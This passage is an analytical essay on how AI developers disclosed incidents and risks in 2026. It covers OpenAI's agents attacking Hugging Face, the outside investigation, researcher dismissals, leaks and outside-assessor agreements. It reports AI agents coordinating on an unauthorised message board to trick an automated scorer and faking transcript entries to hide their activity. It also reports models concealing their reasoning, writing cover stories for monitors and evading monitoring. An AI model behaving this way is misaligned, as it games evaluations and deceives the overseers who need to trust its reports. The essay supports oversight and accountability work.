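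No court has tested the complaint's allegations, and a loss of control does not necessarily mean a successful attack. But if the numbers are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents at most. OpenAI may have been following a narrower rule, under which a developer tells the victim and publishes only the cases that are serious or already widely known. That rule is reasonable for victims, but it does little to establish a norm among developers, because rivals learn nothing from a private notice to the victim.

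The lawsuit may also change how much the next developer discloses. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company's lawyers could conclude that disclosure gives the other side evidence. OpenAI complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found. But the state also accused it of withholding details from investigators, so lawyers could equally conclude that partial disclosure carries more legal risk than full disclosure. Which conclusion companies draw probably depends on whether a court counts early disclosure in a developer's favour.

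Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in its note that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By December there were more cases, but Anthropic had volunteered its incidents, Meta and Google had waited for reporters, and OpenAI had done some of each. International lawyers would hardly call this a consistent practice. The evidence does support something weaker, an expectation that a developer will admit a serious incident once someone outside the company knows of it. None of the four companies denied a well-founded report or argued that the public had no right to know.

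### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face case: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

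OpenAI first described models so intent on passing a cyber test that they stole its solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed less interested in stealing answers than in learning how the automated scorer worked, because many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. This motive is more worrying because developers rely on automated scoring in many other tests.

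The investigators also found attempts at concealment. Agents had faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples the investigators noticed were small trials of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not mention the message board, although the company's responders had begun shutting it down the day before. OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The delay was not long for a complicated investigation, and OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary, but readers of the announcement could not tell that it omitted arguably the most important fact about the attack.

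The outside investigators could also check how complete OpenAI's evidence was, which few readers of a company's own report could do. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have missed agents that behaved in unexpected ways. After the investigators pointed this out in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

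The investigation's limits were just as important. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans for repair. They could not question the main model behind the attack. To review the transcripts, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

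OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers distinguish cuts that protect trade secrets from cuts that change the story. In a footnote, they wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Carnegie and Carson's enforcer faces a similar dilemma and must weigh how publicity affects future cooperation.

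One commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed only OpenAI, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The criticism has some force, particularly because the agreed terms left out whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, a question METR had wanted such investigations to cover. OpenAI described the attack as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Less than three months later, California put the number of losses of control at over 80. OpenAI may still be right that the scale of the July attack was exceptional, but the investigators had no opportunity to test the claim.

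### Incidents that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and someone disclosed, so it favours those with an alert victim, such as Hugging Face, or an insider who talked, as at Meta. It also makes developers that search their records look worse than developers that don't. Anthropic found one affected run in about every 23,500 it examined, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are missing from the table. Their agents may have behaved well, or the companies may have tested them less, never looked for incidents, or found some and not disclosed them.

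The recorded delays are also biased downward. A table drawn up in December 2026 cannot include an intrusion from April 2026 that comes to light in 2028. If any such incidents exist, the true average delay is longer than the recorded one.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial, and the figure is not comparable with California's count. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies before the July disclosures were complete, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR asked developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

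Such logs would be more informative if developers also published how many runs they searched and what they searched for. Readers can judge how rare Anthropic's three incidents were because they know that the incidents came from 141,006 runs.

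## What insiders and journalists reveal, and how far to trust it

When a developer overrules its safety team or shortens a test, no trace appears outside the company, so the public usually finds out only if somebody talks. The people who talk have seen different parts of a developer's practice, face different penalties for describing it, and often hope that their account will lead to some action.

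### What each kind of witness can see

Current employees know the most about present practice, though few of them see the whole company. Some speak openly, including Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah said that his team only advises on launches and that Google's chief executive can overrule it, which is more than most safety frameworks make clear. But he was speaking for himself, not for Google, and employees who speak under their own names will usually leave out anything that could get them fired.

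Former employees have less to fear, but their knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He had been in a position to see both, but he was guessing at other safety researchers' motives when he explained why they had resigned.

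Even insiders depend on public evidence about rivals. Huamani (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI, saying that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. He had been shaken partly by METR's report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. That report was public, so Coxon's alarm about the attack was not independent evidence about OpenAI.

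Outside researchers with partial access can check a company's account only against the records it shows them. During the Hugging Face inquiry, a vice president at OpenAI wanted to make sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, worried that METR would see too little. Outside researchers also rely on employees to tell them which records to ask for.

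Reporters can combine the accounts of people who are afraid to speak openly, and can ask the company to respond. But readers can't identify these sources, so they have to trust the reporter's judgment of them. A "source familiar with the matter" may have attended a meeting or only heard about it secondhand.

### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed the promise could not reveal that it existed. The news site Vox exposed the terms that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days, and the company soon released most former staff from the promise.

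While the terms were secret, outsiders could easily misread the silence of former staff. Someone who said nothing might have been satisfied, or might have been protecting most of their savings.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, because it covered illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to:

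- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but it is less fair to the signatories, who were protesting the agreements that stopped them from giving details.

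OpenAI later published a whistleblowing policy, and by December 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish one, according to Transformer. Lawmakers began to protect some of the staff who report serious dangers. By 2026 OpenAI employees were criticising their employer under their own names. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni wrote while working at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans.

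But the change was not secure. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) listed "fresh clauses gagging staff" among the previous month's scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order of the list suggests that the clauses were Google's.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Within weeks of The Information's report on Astra's design, OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of passing information to the press. They wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at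 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang each gave a different explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's and Balesni's accounts, and Financial Express reports Wang's.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
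| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from it |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak said he received the reason for his dismissal orally, with no details of what he had said or when. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

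OpenAI's public explanation of the firings was general. On 1 October it said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reported. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but it did not describe the breach. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had violated, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

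A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang having access to the inbox. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to how she used the access.

Nobody outside the investigation can say who leaked the story about Astra, what information the three allegedly mishandled, or whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. The disappearing messages make these questions harder to settle, because they could have hidden a leak or erased the researchers' best evidence that there was none. Korbak called using them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

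OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence of a pretext. Employers have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, though he and most of the outside commentators he read were inclined to believe the researchers. OpenAI may also have learned from an earlier case to say less. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said publicly that the company had told him exactly which action he was dismissed for. Mowshowitz discussed this account at the time in *OpenAI #8*, and he thought the explicit reason made OpenAI look worse.

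Both sides could also be sincere. A researcher may think a document is safe to share once he has deleted the technical secrets, while a security team may think the remaining argument reveals what the company is considering. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect staff, but would also make it much easier for OpenAI to show that someone had broken them.

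### Whether staff now speak less

The researchers warned in their letter that the "very public manner" of OpenAI's communications could discourage others, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak later said former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He was in a good position to hear this, but he was relaying other people's fears while disputing his own dismissal. Mowshowitz observed soon after the dismissals that nobody still at OpenAI had commented. Their silence could reflect fear, legal advice, or ignorance of the facts.

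Some people kept talking. In the week of the dismissals, Mowshowitz's *AI #189* noted another resignation, David Robinson's, and a day of testimony in New York City. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios. But someone who has resigned can no longer be fired, and the Axios sources were anonymous. This pattern is at least as consistent with a shift from open to anonymous criticism as with no change. Such a shift would make staff's accounts harder to judge even if the number of critics stayed the same.

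Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether staff at frontier developers feel free to speak. The companies could easily run one. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about extreme risks and what had changed their minds about safety.

The nearest thing to a baseline is a petition from July 2026, in which Wang and 1,385 others asked the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of everyone who worked at a frontier developer, which would imply a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The three researchers said that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, so hundreds of its employees were willing to sign a critical petition before the dismissals. If only 50 of them signed a similar petition now, that would be better evidence of fear than second-hand reports, though some might refuse because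 they had since changed their minds.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills reported in Axios that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Her sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

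OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility starts in training, not at release, and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security. In the replies that Mills printed, neither company disputed the central claim. But both had been warning about their own models for months, so they might have replied similarly even if their staff had been no more worried than usual.

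Some of the main claims are much better supported than others. The companies clearly had stronger models in-house. Anthropic itself had described an unreleased "Model 2" in August, which staff used heavily and found a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). But Anthropic also said that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release, so keeping a model in-house doesn't show that it is too dangerous to release.

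The claim about control also has some support on the record. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI had also admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. The "cover stories" and the idea that control might be impossible rest much more on what the sources told Mills.

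The word "many" is the hardest to assess. Two dozen people are less than 0.2 per cent of the workforce if it is about as large as Wang's guess implies, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Mills didn't claim to have taken a poll, and her report is good evidence of a serious internal argument but weak evidence of how many people were on each side. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits first, but they were reporting a loss of trust rather than a decision they had seen an executive make.

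The sources' motives are also mixed. Employees who own shares in their company stand to lose money if their warnings alarm investors, so those warnings deserve some extra trust. Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time on the morning the story appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nothing shows that the story was the cause. On the other hand, calling a model too powerful to release makes the product look impressive, and people who want new laws have a reason to describe it in frightening terms. Representative Greg Casar responded to the story by calling on fellow Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI developers, and said the American people deserved to hear from the employees directly.

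### How to weigh a leak

An invented example shows how much a report should change a reader's mind. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a developer secretly uses a certain training technique. A newspaper then reports that it does, citing an unnamed source. You judge that such a report had a 36 per cent chance of appearing if the developer uses the technique and a 3 per cent chance if it doesn't. The report is 12 times more likely in the first case, so you multiply the odds by 12 to get 36 to 7, a probability of about 84 per cent.

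The developer responds that the report is "misleading" but doesn't say it is false. A developer that doesn't use the technique could deny using it, so you judge a partial denial to be 2.7 times as likely to come from a developer that does. The odds that this developer uses the technique rise to about 97 to 7, a probability of 93 per cent.

This calculation is only as accurate as the two ratios, and both are easy to overestimate. The source may resent the company or want a law passed. If such motives raise the chance of a false report from 3 to 9 per cent, the report's ratio falls from 12 to 4. The developer may also have a policy of never confirming or denying anything about its methods, in which case a partial denial is not evidence either way and its ratio is 1.

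| Assumption | Report multiplies the odds by | Reply multiplies the odds by | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 2.7 | 93% |
| Source has a motive to exaggerate | 4 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Developer never flatly denies anything | 12 | 1 | 84% |
| Both of these | 4 | 1 | 63% |
| Second report from an independent source | 12 × 12 | 2.7 | over 99% |
| Second report from the same source | 12 | 2.7 | 93% |

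Outsiders often cannot tell the last two rows apart. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted one "source familiar" on the concern among researchers. If that person was also one of Mills's sources in November, the later story confirms less than it seems to. Business Today and IBTimes UK both covered Mills's report without adding witnesses, so all three articles rest on one investigation. Even separate witnesses may share a source, if several employees heard about a test from the same colleague.

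Selective leaking distorts the picture further. Staff rarely tell reporters that a safety review went well. If violations are leaked more often than compliance, developers will underestimate how much their rivals comply. That alone can cause a norm to fail even when most developers would willingly follow it, as in the example of the five developers with different thresholds.

Leaks also make companies with talkative staff look worse than discreet ones. If no report appears about a developer with the leak rates in the example, your estimate should fall from 30 per cent to 22. If the developer's staff are only a tenth as likely to talk, it should fall only to 29, so the absence of damaging stories about such a company is almost no evidence in its favour. If the October dismissals did frighten OpenAI's staff, the absence of stories about OpenAI became less reassuring too.

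A report can also be true but leave out what readers most need to know. The source in the example might know that the developer uses the technique but not how much. A reader whose confidence that the developer uses it rises from 30 to 93 per cent may still have learned almost nothing about whether that use is dangerous.

### Whether exposure and staff pressure change conduct

On his podcast in November 2026, Wiblin argued that exposure works and that more people should make it their job. He wanted staff to object loudly and sometimes quit publicly, reporters to investigate, and experts to explain what companies were doing wrong. He thought this pressure had a remarkable record for the modest effort put into it, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would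 make it harder to keep and recruit talent. He also thought governments would often be too slow.

In Wiblin's example from Anthropic, pressure only partly worked. After critics attacked a leaked draft of a federal AI bill, Anthropic promised to rewrite one section and its chief executive admitted to handling the matter badly, but Wiblin says the company kept the feature he considered most dangerous. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz similarly found the chief executive's response better than the company's first attempts to explain itself, but still found the situation troubling.

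The dismissals at OpenAI are an even less clear case. The three researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with outside assessors, and six weeks later it signed agreements with four assessors. But OpenAI had already promised to bring in assessors before the dismissals, so the outcry may have made no difference. The non-disparagement terms of 2024 support Wiblin's view much better. OpenAI had kept the terms for years and dropped them within days of their exposure, and former staff could verify that the company had released them from the terms.

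Shah thinks it is a mistake to press companies into firm commitments, partly because ideas about what is safe keep changing. He told Wiblin that a few years earlier, people wanted developers to train models on plenty of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) so that the models could help with it. Many researchers now want to filter this research out of the training data, since a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI, or learn about the safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had committed to the earlier advice would now be doing the wrong thing.

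His second reason is that a published promise doesn't bind a company that wants to escape it. He cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which used the word "commit" freely in an early version but had softer wording in later ones. He thought the strong wording had been a mistake and the change was an improvement.

The example about training data is a persuasive argument against promising to use a particular method. It doesn't apply to promises to publish test results or report accidents, because a new discovery is unlikely to make those promises harmful. When Wiblin raised commitments to share information and admit auditors, Shah agreed that these were better, but he still worried that outsiders might not secure sensitive findings, such as those about biological weapons.

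His example of Anthropic's policy has held up well, because the company dropped its promise to pause less than three months after the interview. But critics draw the opposite conclusion from the company's retreats. One contributor to the discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* saw them as a reason not to trust its leadership at all.

Shah also said that he found Google's promises easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because Google is so careful about what it promises. That caution makes broken promises less likely, but it may also mean that Google tells the public little. British parliamentarians accused Google in 2025 of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, though Google denied this. In 2026 it disclosed its agents' intrusions only after a newspaper reported them.

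Wiblin and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Wiblin's better examples are of companies that did something outsiders could soon check, such as releasing former staff from an agreement, while Shah's are of companies that pledged how they would act years later, under commercial pressure nobody could foresee. Critics who want to change conduct will probably get more from demanding actions outsiders can soon check, such as publishing a rule on how staff may talk to assessors, than from demanding another pledge to pause.

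Shah also thinks outsiders should treat a developer as apathetic instead of hostile. In his account, a model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, a change made for safety can upset any of them, and the company can make only a few such changes at a time. He thinks outsiders get further if they specify exactly what the company should do and show that it won't damage anything else. This is useful advice on technical safeguards from someone who has to install them. It applies less well to decisions such as gagging former staff, where executives understand what critics want but don't want to do it.

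## What pledges, outside assessors and unforced publication have brought out

Leakers choose which information they make public. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began voluntarily releasing some information that was equally sensitive. Both let outside assessors work inside their companies, and OpenAI published figures that no law, leak or victim had forced it to reveal. Both companies kept much of the control over what was disclosed.

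### Two matching pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. That term is imprecise because a company's recruiters and its training engineers see very different things, so what the pledges meant would depend on the contracts.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic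 also encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

Accounts differ on how far the agreement excludes model architecture. NDTV reported that METR may not see it, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic may cut "certain model architecture details" from METR's reports. The difference matters for the dispute over readable reasoning because an assessor who had seen a design could confirm that the model didn't loop its layers, even if they couldn't describe the design. Without seeing it, they would have to rely on what staff said.

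No other assessor of Anthropic has terms as good as METR's. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only the top two let an assessor publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Even if the two assessors were equally competent, a favourable review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable review from SecureBio.

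OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; interviews only with staff OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
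| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered an assessor's main job. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also stressed that outside researchers need to interview employees, who can tell them what they are missing.

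OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a weaker one of the gap between the pilot and Altman's promise. METR had described in October what good access would look like, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR's own proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

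Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that in his last week he saw assessors negotiating over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms fit his account.

The matching pledges made OpenAI's shortfall easy to see. Altman had publicly named a standard, OpenAI and the assessors published many of the terms, and critics compared the terms with the standard within a day. Critics couldn't make that comparison for most earlier promises, because nobody had arranged to publish what the companies did next.

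### What the White House Accord adds

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant promise as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord therefore extended outside assessment to four companies beyond the two that had made the September pledges. But it is voluntary, and a signatory could probably satisfy it with a much narrower review than Amodei and Altman had promised.

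The Accord also gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company's November announcement said the assessments supported its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true, but noticed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned Altman's stronger pledge, and took the omission as a sign of retreat. A joint agreement can lower expectations if companies that had promised more start to measure themselves against the common minimum.

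The White House's previous round of commitments is not an encouraging precedent, since companies received on average only about half the available points in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Outside assessors could raise such scores, even if companies did nothing differently, by confirming precautions that a company already takes but has never described.

### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows in detail how an assessor can report on evidence that it isn't free to publish. Its rules apply at successive stages of the work:

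1. Apollo and OpenAI agree on the claims, models and periods under review. There are four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
2. OpenAI supplies relevant code, data and training results. It may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
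3. Apollo interviews staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
4. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company confirms it on the record.
5. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
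6. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo will publish two reports under these rules. Each will list the questions it couldn't assess.

The right to report a refusal matters because ordinary silence may only mean that a developer has nothing to report, and this ambiguity is one of the things that prevent unravelling. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to attest, readers know that an informed person raised something relevant and that OpenAI chose not to confirm it.

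Suppose readers think there is a 20 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models has attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo then reports that it asked OpenAI for an attestation about something it had heard on this subject, and that OpenAI refused. If such a report had a 30 per cent chance of appearing if a model had attempted subversion and a 10 per cent chance if none had, the odds of an attempt rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. OpenAI could prevent most of that rise by attesting to a harmless explanation, so it has a reason to attest whenever it has such an explanation.

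The rule would stop working if OpenAI refused every request as a matter of policy, because it would then refuse whether the facts were innocent or damaging. The rule also doesn't help with anything Apollo never hears about. An employee who knows of a problem but isn't on the authorised list has to talk knowing that OpenAI will find out, only weeks after the company dismissed three researchers over their handling of information. The usefulness of Apollo's right to report refusals therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI lets it interview.

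Even so, the terms are clearly better than earlier ones. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote that it reported assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant. METR and Redwood Research also worked under restrictive terms in the summer of 2026, when each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public learned that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors, but readers could not tell how many other findings OpenAI had removed.

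A bare refusal is not very informative. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, states that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can't tell from this whether Apollo had too little time, too little access or results it couldn't interpret. The new terms allow an explanation of what the refusal prevented Apollo from concluding, which would be far more useful.

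### What METR's questionnaire drew out

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR sent the same questionnaire to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four stated that they did not use architectures that let a model think in "neuralese" instead of English (Cotra 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Meta's answer is especially useful because the company has otherwise said little about readable reasoning.

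Developers that volunteer nothing will apparently take a position when a credible outsider asks several of them at once, as governments have on cyber law. But the answers didn't prevent the argument over Astra four months later. "Neuralese" is a loose term, and a company whose model loops a few layers could sincerely deny using it. Answers would have been easier to compare if the question had been about the longest chain of steps a model can perform without writing anything down.

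Cotra, who works at METR, openly described the process as restrictive. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned models, so METR couldn't ask companies to describe their training in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material. When a wider group could do so, they raised many considerations the small team had missed.

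A questionnaire is therefore useful for collecting stated positions on known dangers, but it is unlikely to reveal new ones, such as the message boards on which OpenAI's agents were exchanging files that same May.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing assessor reports so far concern how quickly AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's account of this in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Unfavourable public verdicts like this are the best evidence that an assessor is independent, since a captured assessor would probably keep its doubts private.

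METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Both estimates were very uncertain.

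Much of the detail was new to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In informal polls, staff using the most capable one guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

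METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Studies of published documents could not have established this. The finding shows that readers of one of the industry's most detailed risk reports would have underestimated the acceleration, though it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

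Most of the evidence for these conclusions remains hidden. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR said that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's had doubts about how to interpret the data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also wrote that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

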